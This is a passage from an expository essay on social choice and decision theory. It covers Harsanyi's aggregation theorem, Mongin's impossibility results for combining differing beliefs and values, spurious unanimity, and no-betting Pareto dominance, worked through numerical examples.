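This agent violates unanimity when we add a third outcome, d, which both parties value at 0.6. They both prefer a, worth 0.8 to each of them, to getting d for certain, but the agent values a at 0.51 and d at 0.6, so it prefers d.

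The agent could move closer to party 1 by adopting p = 0.8 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It would then value a at 0.74 and rank it above d, as both parties do, but it would still violate weak Pareto on other acts. Let m be a lottery that gives c with probability 0.6 and c′ otherwise, so that it is worth 0.6 to party 1 and 0.4 to party 2. Act f yields d if E occurs and m otherwise, and act g yields m if E occurs and d otherwise. Party 1 is indifferent between f and g because it values d and m equally. Party 2 prefers g because it prefers d to m and expects E not to occur. The agent also prefers d to m, since it gives party 2 some weight, but it expects E to occur and so prefers f. If we replace g with a lottery that gives c with probability 0.01 and g otherwise, both parties prefer that lottery to f, but the agent still prefers f.

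The only remedy is to give party 2 no weight, as a short version of Mongin's proof shows. Acts mix in agreed proportions as lotteries do, so the first part of Harsanyi's argument still works. For every act, the agent's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own probabilities, plus a constant. Beliefs don't affect the expected utility of an act that yields the same outcome in every state, so the agent's utility for outcomes must be w1u1 + w2u2 plus a constant, with the same weights.

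Now suppose we change only what an act yields if E occurs. The change alters the parties' utilities in that event by Δu1 and Δu2. The weighted sum of their expected utilities changes by 0.8w1Δu1 + 0.2w2Δu2. If we use the agent's own probability for E instead, its expected utility changes by p(w1Δu1 + w2Δu2). These are two ways of calculating the same quantity, so

w1(p − 0.8)Δu1 + w2(p − 0.2)Δu2 = 0.

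Replacing m with d changes only party 2's utility, so w2(p − 0.2) must be 0. A similar replacement that changes only party 1's utility shows that w1(p − 0.8) must also be 0. Since p can't be both 0.2 and 0.8, at least one of the weights must be zero. If w2 is zero and the agent isn't indifferent to everything, then w1 is nonzero, so p must be 0.8 and the agent has party 1's beliefs and values.

### The impossibility theorems

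*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) studies procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. It shows that if such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and guarantees Pareto optimality, the group's beliefs must always be those of one particular member.

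In 1989 Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a version of this result for two parties that doesn't need a general procedure. They took one pair of parties and asked whether any expected-utility ranking respects their shared preferences. This addresses the possible objection that the result depends on requiring beliefs and values to be combined separately. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, then proved a theorem for any number of parties in Savage's framework.

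The result is simplest for two parties. Suppose that their probabilities differ, and that their utility functions are neither equivalent nor exact opposites once we allow for changes of zero and unit. If the agent also maximizes subjective expected utility, the Pareto conditions have these consequences:

| The agent satisfies | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | adopt one party's beliefs, along with that party's utility function or its exact reverse |
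| Weak or semistrong Pareto | adopt one party's beliefs and utility function |
| Strong Pareto | impossible |

Mongin calls a party a dictator if the agent adopts its beliefs and values, even if the party did nothing to gain this position. Strong Pareto rules out even dictatorship. Party 1 is indifferent between f and g and party 2 prefers g, so strong Pareto requires the agent to prefer g. An agent that copies party 1 is indifferent between them.

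With three or more parties, the theorem needs stronger assumptions, one about utility functions and one about probabilities. If no party's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, an agent that satisfies weak Pareto must adopt some party's beliefs. If no party's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', such an agent must adopt some party's utility function. The weights in these sums can be positive or negative. When both assumptions hold, the beliefs and the utility function must come from the same party.

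Strong Pareto again leads to an impossibility. An agent can satisfy it under the assumption about utilities only if all the parties have the same beliefs, and under the assumption about probabilities only if every pair of utility functions is either equivalent or exactly opposed.

These assumptions matter because adding parties can make a compromise possible. Suppose we add a third party with party 1's beliefs and party 2's values, and a fourth with party 2's beliefs and party 1's values. An agent that gives E a probability of ½ and weights u1 and u2 equally now satisfies strong Pareto, because every combination of belief and value appears exactly once, which makes the agent's expected utility proportional to the sum of the four parties' expected utilities. The agent is still indifferent between a and b, but the two new parties prefer b, so the preference for a is no longer unanimous.

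Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, say the theorem indirectly challenges the normative relevance of Harsanyi's result. It also casts doubt on the common practice in economics of using the Pareto principle to evaluate institutions, such as financial markets, by what people prefer before they know how things will turn out.

### Shared beliefs, shared values and small disagreements

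If the parties have the same beliefs, the agent can adopt them, and Harsanyi's theorem applies as before.

If the parties have the same utility function, the agent can adopt it and average their beliefs. For example, if both parties wanted c, an agent that also wanted c could satisfy strong Pareto by assigning E any probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

A solution also exists when the parties' values are exactly opposed, but it is a strange one. Without d, the parties in the example are exact opposites, since whatever raises the chance of c lowers the chance of c′. An agent that wants c and gives E a probability of 0.95 satisfies strong Pareto, because its expected utility is 1.25 times party 1's plus 0.25 times party 2's, minus 0.25. It is hard to see this as a compromise, since the agent adopts party 1's values and a belief more extreme than either party's.

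The theorem applies even when the parties' beliefs differ only slightly, but the closer their beliefs are, the less the agent has to violate unanimity. Suppose the parties give E probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the agent uses ½ and gives each party a weight of ½. Both parties now prefer a to b by only 0.02, and the agent is still indifferent. More generally, if both parties prefer one act to another, the agent never ranks the preferred act lower by more than 0.02, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. In Nascimento's terms, the agent almost respects unanimity.

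### Letting values depend on the state

An agent can satisfy strong Pareto by adding up the parties' expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own probabilities. With weights of 1, a is worth 1.6, d 1.2 and b 0.4, and both parties agree with this order.

But this agent no longer values outcomes the same way in every state. If E occurs, c contributes 0.8 to the total and c′ contributes 0.2. If E doesn't occur, the contributions are reversed. Mongin proves that if we require only the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and allow values to vary by state, weighted sums of this kind are the only solutions.

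Mongin finds this escape unimpressive because we can no longer infer the agent's beliefs from its ranking. The same ranking could come from an agent that gives E a probability of ½, or from one that gives it 0.8 and has different utilities in each state. If we drop the link between an agent's choices and its beliefs, he writes, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind restored the link in 1983 by also considering how a person would rank acts under a different, specified set of probabilities. Mongin applies the Pareto conditions to both these hypothetical rankings and the actual ones, and a local form of the impossibility returns. Within any group of states where the parties' values are sufficiently diverse, the agent must adopt one party's relative probabilities.

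He concedes that this diversity may be missing in some states. One vacationer may care about rock climbing and canoeing while another cares about picnics and swimming, but in bad weather both may be indifferent among all four activities. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) likewise find that the conditions for a compromise between two parties remain very restrictive when values can depend on the state.

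### Giving up a complete ranking

The agent could instead have an incomplete ranking, as a unanimity-only agent does. In Bewley's model, a person has a set of probability distributions and rates one act at least as high as another only if the first act's expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set.

In 2016 Danan, Gajdos, Brian Hill and Tallon studied the case where the agent and all the parties have rankings of this kind. They found that under semistrong Pareto, the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and every distribution in the agent's set must also belong to the set of every party with a positive weight.

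Suppose party 1 considers every probability for E from 0.4 to 0.8, and party 2 considers every probability from 0.2 to 0.6. The agent can then use any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and give both parties positive weight. The original conflict disappears because neither party is sure whether E is more or less likely than not, so neither ranks a above b. If the parties' sets don't overlap, the agent must give at least one party zero weight.

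Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, asks whether compromise is easier when beliefs come in degrees of plausibility. In his model, each party assigns every probability distribution a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. The party rates f at least as high as g if, under every distribution, f's expected utility plus the penalty is at least as great as g's expected utility. An implausible distribution can therefore prevent this judgment only if g is much better than f under it. These rankings may be intransitive as well as incomplete.

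Nakamura assumes independent prospects, so that no party's utility function is redundant, and proves that semistrong Pareto again requires the agent's utility function to be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. Semistrong Pareto also requires the agent's penalty for each distribution to be at least as large as every party's penalty multiplied by that party's weight.

The agent must assign a penalty of zero to at least one distribution. Every party with a positive weight must then also assign that distribution a penalty of zero, so all parties can have positive weights only if they share a most plausible distribution.

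This condition is surprisingly strict. Suppose party 1's penalty for a probability p is (p − 0.50)² and party 2's is (p − 0.51)². Their views are nearly identical, and neither rules out any probability. But for every p, at least one of the penalties is positive, so the agent must ignore one of the parties. If both parties had considered every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, without finding some more plausible than others, the agent could have given weight to both.

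When the parties do share a most plausible distribution, an ordinary expected-utility agent can adopt it as its belief, give every party a positive weight and satisfy semistrong Pareto. In Nakamura's model, then, giving up a complete or transitive ranking doesn't help the agent include more parties. The parties' own indecision is what allows a compromise. When each party has a single probability distribution and these differ, even an undecided agent must ignore someone if it has to rank a above b whenever both parties do.

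## Spurious unanimity: agreement for conflicting reasons

The impossibility theorems require an agent to share every unanimous preference, even when, as with a over b, the parties disagree about both the facts and the values. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an observer no reason to prefer a.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar case. Some voters want to pass an amendment and believe that more than two thirds of the electorate agree with them. The others want to reject it and believe that more than two thirds are on their side. Everyone expects to win under a two-thirds rule, so everyone supports it, but at most one side can be right about the electorate.

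### Why the observer isn't bound

Mongin first separates the Pareto principle from two others that people often confuse with it. One is democratic sovereignty, the principle that what citizens decide unanimously should happen. But a unanimous vote doesn't always reflect a unanimous preference, since some voters may have preferred a rival candidate and voted strategically. The other is the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone more welfare. But people sometimes prefer what is worse for them, like a smoker who would rather continue although quitting would be better overall. Without support from these principles, the Pareto principle is only the requirement that an observer follow people's shared preferences because they have them.

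His argument against this has three premises:

1. The observer must have reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. People's preferences between the options are not in themselves such reasons.
3. The observer may draw reasons only from people's preferences and from their reasons for those preferences.

Mongin defends the second premise by noting that a preference may be a mere taste. If someone prefers reading to exercise, it doesn't follow that they should read more, or that libraries should get more money. This holds even if everyone shares the taste. The third premise expresses the individualism behind the Pareto principle, since it keeps observers from adding their own values.

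The second and third premises together imply that the observer's reasons must come from people's reasons. When those reasons conflict, the observer can't adopt all of them, and the third premise rules out any further principle for choosing among them. The observer then has no reason to share the unanimous preference, so by the first premise that preference isn't binding. The observer has no reason for the opposite preference either, and Mongin accepts that the deliberation reaches no definite result.

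Mongin's main example is a bridge between two countries. L is poor but has old crafts, gentle farming and a peaceful way of life. Its neighbor T is growing fast and has damaged its traditions and environment in the process. One group in L expects the bridge to bring an influx of people and products from T, and hopes this will sweep away customs it considers backward. The rest of L's people think their country is too small to interest T's businessmen, so they expect a little more convenience and no threat to a way of life they value. An international organization will pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree. They do, but Mongin thinks the organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to fund it. Either the influx comes and the second group has supported something it wanted to avoid, or it doesn't and the first group won't get the change it hoped for.

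The observer may still need to choose between the two sets of reasons, even though each supports the bridge. In the case of a and b, a is better if either party is right about everything, but b is better if party 1 is right about E and party 2 is right about the outcomes. The argument that an option must be better "whichever candidate is right" therefore fails for candidates that combine beliefs with values, unless we can exclude such mixed cases.

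### How this differs from the impossibility theorem

Most writers respond to the impossibility theorem by keeping the axioms of expected utility and giving up unanimity, because they consider the axioms requirements of rationality. Mongin notes that this response is only as good as the case for applying the axioms to an observer who judges on behalf of others. Diamond's example of the fair coin flip is one reason to doubt that they apply.

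Later versions of the theorem use weaker assumptions. According to Mongin and Pivato, the impossibility persists even if we replace independence with statewise dominance, the condition that an act is better if its outcome is better in every state. Statewise dominance still constrains how the observer ranks acts, whereas the argument from spurious unanimity assumes only that the observer must have reasons and must get them from the people concerned. This argument is less precise than a theorem, and someone can reject it by denying one of its premises, but it gives an independent reason to give up the requirement that most writers already wanted to drop.

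### A restricted principle and the urn

Mongin considers restricting the Pareto principle instead of abandoning it. Under the restricted version, a unanimous preference binds the observer if and only if people also agree on the rankings of probabilities and utilities behind it. This doesn't constrain how the observer ranks a and b, since the parties disagree about both E and the outcomes. The restriction also blocks the proof of the impossibility theorem, which must apply the Pareto principle to at least one spurious case and one genuine one. Observers who follow the restricted principle can maximize expected utility without copying anyone.

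He rejects it because it would force the observer to accept unanimous judgments of probability. Suppose everyone prefers a prize to nothing, so the observer must too, and everyone thinks some event F is more likely than not. They then all prefer a bet that pays the prize if F occurs to one that pays it if F doesn't. Since they agree on both probabilities and utilities, the observer must share this preference. If the observer maximizes expected utility and gives F probability p, the first bet's expected utility exceeds the second's by 2p − 1 times the difference in utility between the prize and nothing. This is positive only if p is greater than ½, so the observer must also think F more likely than not.

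To show that unanimous probability judgments can mislead, Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10 percent are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Everyone knows the proportions and the procedure. An observer who has seen neither ball then asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (0 or 2) or odd (1).

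Before the draws, the chance of an even total is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Someone who draws a black ball thinks the total is even with probability 0.9, because it is even only if the other ball is also black. Someone who draws a white ball thinks it is even with probability 0.1. Suppose both people say an odd total is more likely. Each must have drawn a white ball, so the observer can conclude that the total is 2, which is even. Averaging their probabilities, a common method called linear pooling, would give an even total a probability of 0.1 even though it is certain.

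We can turn this into a choice between bets. If both people want the same prize, they prefer to bet on an odd total, because they give it a probability of 0.9 and an even total only 0.1. But the observer knows that the bet on an even total will win. Mongin's derivation assumes that the observer maximizes expected utility, but this version assumes only that the observer prefers a certain prize to no prize. So even people who agree on both the probabilities and the values can be unanimously wrong about what to choose.

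The problem disappears if the two people hear each other's judgments. Each can then work out that the other also drew a white ball, so both become certain that the total is even, and the observer should agree with them. One exchange may not be enough in more complicated cases. Mongin conjectures that for any finite number of exchanges, someone could construct an example in which unanimous judgments still mislead the observer. He connects this to a theorem that Aumann proved in 1976. It says that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, then those updated probabilities must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

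In the urn example, the observer trusts both people and learns more from their answers than either of them knows. An observer can also reject a consensus out of distrust. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes experts who all value an uncertain option at 100 but have very different beliefs. Their disagreement makes the decision maker doubt the consensus and choose a safe option. According to the paper, unanimity conditions are more plausible when the decision maker is confident in the experts.

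*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out that unanimity can be spurious even when two people share a set of probabilities. Suppose both parties consider every probability for E from 0.2 to 0.8 and judge each act by its lowest expected utility. Act a gives party 1 a utility of 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, and gives party 2 the reverse. Each party therefore values a at 0.2 and prefers a guaranteed utility of 0.3. But party 1 rejects a because E may be unlikely, while party 2 rejects it because E may be likely. An observer who averages their utilities values a at 0.5 in every state and prefers it to the guaranteed outcome.

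### The cynics and the sentimentalists

Mongin thinks that agreement can be spurious even when there is no uncertainty at all. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will have two consequences. L's traditional way of life will disappear, and its poor will have more convenience. One group, the cynics, would like to lose the traditions without helping the poor, because they expect people who are better off to demand more say in politics. The other group, the sentimentalists, would like to help the poor and keep the traditions. Each group cares more about the consequence it likes than about the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. We can give the consequences illustrative values:

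| | Traditions disappear | Convenience for the poor | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynics | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Sentimentalists | −1 | +3 | +2 |

Mongin argues that the observer has to decide whether the two consequences are good or bad, and that the Pareto principle doesn't help with this. An observer who supports the bridge must have adopted either the cynics' reasons or the sentimentalists'.

That isn't quite right if the observer can take a weighted sum. Any weights that add up to 1 give the bridge a value of +2, so the observer can support it without choosing between the groups. The result changes only if the observer weights the groups differently for different consequences. For example, an observer who fully agrees with the sentimentalists about traditions and with the cynics about convenience values the bridge at −2. More generally, the observer rejects the bridge if the weight they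 give the cynics' view of convenience exceeds the weight they give the cynics' view of traditions by more than 0.5.

Sher (2020), in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*, argues that if people form their preferences by combining several criteria, an observer who takes those criteria directly into account will naturally violate the Pareto principle in some cases.

Economists have mostly accepted such objections only for choices under uncertainty. Mongin thinks this is because they are used to dividing a preference into parts only in that context, and elsewhere take preferences as given. He mentions an exception, Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 proposal that consumers want the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. Similarly, neither group in L wants a bridge for its own sake.

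### Does the argument undercut Harsanyi's theorem?

If agreement for conflicting reasons never binds the agent, the argument for Harsanyi's theorem can fail even when everyone accepts the same probabilities. The proof relied on both candidates valuing a coin flip between A and B the same as a 75 percent chance of C and a 25 percent chance of S. But candidate 1 values the coin flip because it might yield A, and candidate 2 because it might yield B. If this agreement doesn't bind the agent, the agent's utility for C is left undetermined. Candidates with different values will nearly always have different reasons for the preferences they share, so the theorem would apply mainly to candidates that hardly differ.

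The argument would also discredit much ordinary compromise. Metschl cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who both prefer a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion to having no plan. Their aims clearly differ, but it would be odd to say that their agreement counts for nothing.

The parties who prefer a to b contradict each other about E, and would no longer agree if they learned whether E occurs. The Catholic and the communist, by contrast, need not disagree about any fact, and more information about the plan need not divide them. A coin flip between A and B is an intermediate case, because the result will be bad according to one candidate even though neither evaluation relies on mistaken probabilities.

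When the candidates come from uncertainty about what matters, the objection has some force, but we can meet it without giving up unanimity. If either the cynics' or the sentimentalists' value function is right as a whole, the bridge is better than no bridge. The agent could go wrong only if the right value function combines −1 for the loss of traditions with −1 for convenience. If that is a serious possibility, this function belongs in the set of candidates. Once the agent adds it, the candidates no longer unanimously favor the bridge, so the mistake came from leaving out a candidate rather than from respecting unanimity.

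The mixed cases are much harder to exclude when the parties have their own beliefs, because whether E occurs usually has no bearing on whether c is better than c′. The parts of a value function, by contrast, may depend on each other. A moral theory that explains why traditions matter may also explain how much convenience matters, so combining half of it with half of a rival theory may make no sense. Mongin's argument is therefore much stronger against unanimity based on conflicting beliefs than against Harsanyi's premise.

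### Consent and the right to make a mistake

A defender of the Pareto principle can deny Mongin's second premise and say that people's preferences deserve respect whatever the reasons behind them. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes this as the usual view in economics, where agreement about outcomes is enough, and then asks when it is justified.

In his example, two people would share the profits of an investment equally. It pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise, so it needs more than a 10 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. The first person gives the two events probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and the second gives them 10 and 90 percent. Both conclude that the chance of success is 9 percent and that they shouldn't invest. But if we average their probabilities for each event, we get 50 percent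 for both. The chance of success is then 25 percent, which makes the investment look excellent.

Nehring assumes that the two people know each other's views and have nothing left to discuss. An observer who made them invest would then be overruling them about their own money, using a probability that both reject. He gives two defenses of leaving the decision to them. The first, which he calls the pluralist defense, is that rational people can disagree even when they have the same information, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is irrational. The second, the liberal defense, is that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

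Neither defense works well if the same two people are trustees investing for a child. The money isn't theirs, so their preferences matter only as evidence about what would be best for the child. Nehring argues that the trustees may then be right to invest, since all the relevant evidence is in their judgments about the two events. He admits that this is odd, because either trustee acting alone would rightly refuse. The conclusion also depends on combining their judgments by something like an arithmetic mean. If they instead take the geometric mean of their probabilities (the square root of the product), each event has a 30 percent chance and the investment has a 9 percent chance of success, so they would refuse.

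How much weight an agent should give to agreement among its principals therefore depends on what they are deciding. If the decision affects only their own interests and they know that they disagree about the facts, their consent is a good reason to do what they agree on. Metschl notes that people might insist on a unanimous choice even when they know that their beliefs and values differ radically. If the principals are advisers on a matter that affects others, the agent is in the position of the trustees. An agent that is unsure which moral theory is right is also closer to a trustee, since a theory has no interests and can't consent.

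Mongin could accept much of this. He allows that a unanimous decision by citizens may be legitimate under the principle of democratic sovereignty, but its legitimacy would come from their having decided it, not from their preference for it. Consent may also justify less than the Pareto principle does. The consent of the people of L is a reason not to stop them from building a bridge with their own money, but it doesn't show that the bridge is better or that an international organization ought to pay for it.

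### Respecting agreement only about outcomes

The ex post school in welfare economics, whose members include Peter Hammond, avoids the problem by applying the Pareto principle only to outcomes. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, so must the observer. But people's agreement about acts with uncertain outcomes isn't binding, and the observer ranks those acts by expected utility. Mongin and Pivato explain that the observer has to take people's values as given, because values are neither correct nor incorrect, but can dispute their probabilities by pointing to evidence. Respecting unanimity about uncertain acts would give people authority over facts as well as values.

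This approach doesn't determine the observer's own probabilities. If the observer gives party 1 more weight, for instance, the choice between a and b depends entirely on whether E is more likely than not, which the ex post school doesn't settle. Mongin says its members offer at best the reasonable but vague advice to consider all relevant information. That information can include people's preferences between uncertain acts. In the urn example, the observer learns from those preferences whether E is more likely than not, so the observer can't ignore them under this approach.

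A deeper objection is that outcomes are themselves uncertain. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer might get a cramp and drown, so how much someone wants to swim depends partly on how likely they think that is. If every outcome is like this, people's preferences between outcomes also reflect their beliefs, and the ex post school has no reason to treat them differently from preferences between prospects.

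In the bridge example, if "L has a bridge" counts as an outcome, both groups prefer it, so the observer must too. If we split that outcome into a bridge with a flood of newcomers and a bridge without one, the groups may disagree about the first, and the observer may come to oppose the bridge. According to Mongin and Pivato, Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse constructed a case in which an observer who keeps refining the outcomes this way switches between two options forever, and concluded that there is no genuine ex post alternative. Broome considers the objection strong but not necessarily conclusive, because we could take complete possible worlds as the outcomes, which would leave nothing uncertain. But people rarely have preferences about anything so detailed, so the observer would have to work out what they would prefer.

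Broome thinks the Pareto principle is false because it mixes two ideas. In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) calls it an "ill-begotten hybrid" that tries to link individual preferences with the general good. In his view, we should link either people's preferences with what should come about, as democracy does, or what is good for each person with what is good overall. Mongin draws a similar contrast but would allow a unanimity principle that refers to preferences, provided it also takes people's reasons into account.

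Broome accordingly restates Harsanyi's theorem so that each person's utility function represents what is better for that person instead of what the person prefers. He argues that judging which uncertain prospect is better for someone presupposes probabilities that are the same for everyone, so the conflict over beliefs can't arise. For the people of L, whether the bridge is a good prospect depends on how likely the flood of newcomers is, and each group's own forecast matters only as evidence of that likelihood. An agent that follows Broome would take its principals' interests as the candidate value functions and evaluate them all with a single set of probabilities, which it would still have to find.

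## Weaker unanimity conditions that allow aggregation

Broome's approach leaves the agent to find its own probabilities. Other economists have tried to derive both the agent's probabilities and its values from the parties' preferences, by requiring the agent to respect only some unanimous agreements. Mongin considered and rejected one such restriction, but others lead to definite formulas for combining beliefs and values.

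### Agreement about acts with accepted probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues (2004) illustrate spurious unanimity with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Both want to fight because each gives himself at least an 85 percent chance of winning. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason for society to prefer the duel.

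The paper therefore restricts unanimity to acts with accepted probabilities, meaning that all the parties give the same probability to every event that affects the outcome. If every party is indifferent between two such acts, the agent must be indifferent too. An expected-utility agent satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function U and its probabilities P have the form

U = w1u1 + … + wnun + b and P = v1p1 + … + vnpn,

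where p1, …, pn are the parties' probabilities and v1, …, vn add up to 1.

The proof starts with events to which every party gives a probability of ½. Every party is indifferent between betting on such an event and betting against it for the same prize, so the agent must be indifferent too, and therefore also gives the event a probability of ½. Because Savage's theory lets us divide events as finely as we like, it follows that the agent's probability for any event depends only on the list of the parties' probabilities for it. Mixing two lists mixes the agent's probabilities in the same proportions, so the agent's probability is a weighted sum of the parties' probabilities, for the same reason that its utility was a weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights add up to 1 because everyone gives the certain event a probability of 1. We can also build an act with accepted probabilities to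 match any ordinary lottery, so Harsanyi's theorem gives the formula for U.

A condition about accepted probabilities also restricts the agent's beliefs about disputed events. Suppose there are three states. Party 1 gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and party 2 gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so they disagree about all three. Suppose also that they agree a spinner has a 25 percent chance of landing on red, whichever state is true. Consider the event that either state 2 is true, or state 1 is true and the spinner lands on red. Party 1 gives this event 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, and party 2 gives it 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. The condition therefore requires the agent to give it 0.45 too. This restricts the agent's beliefs to the straight line through the parties' beliefs, which includes their average, (0.4, 0.35, 0.25).

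The condition doesn't apply to acts a and b from the two-act construction, because the parties give E probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent gives party 1's beliefs a weight of v and party 2's a weight of 1 − v, its probability for E is 0.2 + 0.6v, and the advantage of a over b is

1.2(v − ½)(w1 − w2).

The choice of v does not constrain w1 or w2. The agent might rely mostly on party 1 for facts, because party 1 is better informed, and still give more weight to party 2's values. With v = ¾, w1 = ¼ and w2 = ¾, the agent prefers b by 0.15, although both parties prefer a by 0.6.

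Some weights may be negative, since the condition concerns only indifference. In the three-state example, the agent could adopt (0.7, 0.275, 0.025), which is more extreme than either party's belief. We can rule out negative weights by also requiring the agent to respect unanimous preferences between bets when all the parties want the same prize. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) use a result of Mongin's to show that an expected-utility agent satisfies this second requirement exactly when its beliefs are a weighted average of the parties' beliefs with no negative weights, though one party may still get all the weight.

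### When an accepted probability is misleading

Agreement about a probability can itself be spurious. In the urn example, both people gave an odd total a probability of 0.9. The 2004 condition therefore requires the agent to do the same, although their answers together prove that the total is even.

Pivato and Tchouante describe a case in which the agent starts out sharing the mistaken probability. A simplified version has four possible states, a central one with a probability of 10 percent and three outer ones with 30 percent each. Two parties and the agent each privately learn that a different two of the outer states are false. Each is left with the central state and one outer state, and so gives the central state a probability of 25 percent. All three would rather win a prize if an outer state is true than if the central one is. Yet any two of them could rule out every outer state by sharing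 what they had learned.

Each party assigns probability zero to the states it has ruled out, so its beliefs show what it has learned. Pivato and Tchouante point out that an agent that knows these beliefs well enough to apply the condition could therefore pool the parties' information instead.

People can also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, imagines citizens who all think leaving the European Union would harm the British economy, some because they believe the government's advisers said so and were right, and others because they believe the advisers denied it and were wrong.

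Accepting agreed probabilities has a further odd effect in Nehring's investment example. Both people regard two events as independent and think they have a 9 percent chance of occurring together. The agent must accept that 9 percent, and it refuses the investment, as they would. But if it averages their beliefs equally, it gives each event a 50 percent chance, which would make the joint chance 25 percent if the events were independent. The agent therefore treats the events as dependent, although both people think they are independent.

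### No-betting Pareto dominance

A unanimity condition limited to acts whose probabilities everyone accepts leaves out many agreements that seem harmless. Suppose a computer scientist has an idea for a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor who thinks the chance is only 30 percent offers to provide the $1 million for half of the profit. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because the investor would gain on average at any probability of success above one in six, and the computer scientist risks nothing.

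The example comes from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), which contrasts it with two people who bet a dollar on whether the price of oil will exceed $100. One thinks the probability is 2/3 and the other thinks it is 1/3. Mathematically, the bet is the same as a trade between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas. But at least one of the bettors must have the wrong probability, whereas tastes can't be mistaken.

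Under their definition, one option no-betting Pareto-dominates another if everyone affected by the change prefers the first option given their own beliefs, and there is some single belief that, if they all shared it, would also lead them all to prefer that option. The founder and the investor meet both conditions, but the bettors fail the second.

We can check the second condition without knowing what anyone believes. A suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected parties, the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state. If each party has a weight of 1, the sum is always 1 under both a and b, because one party gets 1 and the other gets 0 whether or not E occurs. No shared belief can therefore make both parties prefer a to b. Both parties value outcome d at 0.6, so replacing d with a lowers the sum from 1.2 to 1 in every state,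 and that change also fails the condition.

The definition only removes comparisons from ordinary Pareto dominance. Since neither a nor b dominates the other, an agent that requires no-betting dominance before it makes a change will keep whichever it already has. It won't arrange a bet between its principals or undo one they have already made.

Nor does the definition give us a new version of Harsanyi's theorem. Here is a change that both parties want, with utilities in hundredths:

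| | If E occurs | If E doesn't occur | Average by own belief | Average if P(E) = 0.75 | Average if P(E) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | +6 | −14 | +2 | +1 | −4 |
| Party 2 | −1 | +4 | +3 | +0.25 | +1.5 |

The change passes the test, because both parties would still want it if they gave E a probability of 0.75. But an agent that gives E a probability of ½ and weights the parties equally rejects it. We can construct a similar change for any agent that gives E a probability below 0.8, and a mirror image for any agent that gives it one above 0.2. So no expected-utility agent that gives positive weight to both parties can accept every no-betting improvement. Gilboa and colleagues don't require such an agent. They intend their definition for voluntary trades, and consider a complete ranking more suitable when a country must make a collective decision, such as whether to use nuclear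 power.

The shared belief may also be one that nobody holds. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and could put them into a joint investment. Abigail is certain of state 1, where she would get 3 and Bart nothing, and Bart is certain of state 2, where the payoffs are reversed. In state 3, which both consider impossible, each would get 4. Both would gain on average if all three states were equally likely, so the investment passes. The paper defends this result by arguing that if one of them must be wrong, both might be. But it admits that we could then make any unanimous preference pass by adding a state in which the change brings everyone eternal bliss.

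Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test, which requires every party to prefer the change under every party's beliefs. Suppose both parties value an outcome e at 0.3. Replacing e with a passes the no-betting test because a is worth 0.5 to each party under a shared probability of ½ for E. It fails the stricter test because a is worth only 0.2 to party 1 under party 2's beliefs.

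An expected-utility agent can respect every agreement of this stricter kind. If it takes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs, its expected utility for an act is

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼEⱼ[uᵢ],

where Eⱼ[uᵢ] is the act's expected utility for party i by party j's beliefs. If every term favors a change, so does the total. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* extends a theorem by Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu which implies that only such agents pass, provided the parties all strictly prefer one outcome to another. So we can reach the averaging formula without relying on accepted probabilities, and the urn and the four-state example don't directly undermine this route. They still count against the formula itself, because it gives the wrong answer in both.

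### Averaging and updating

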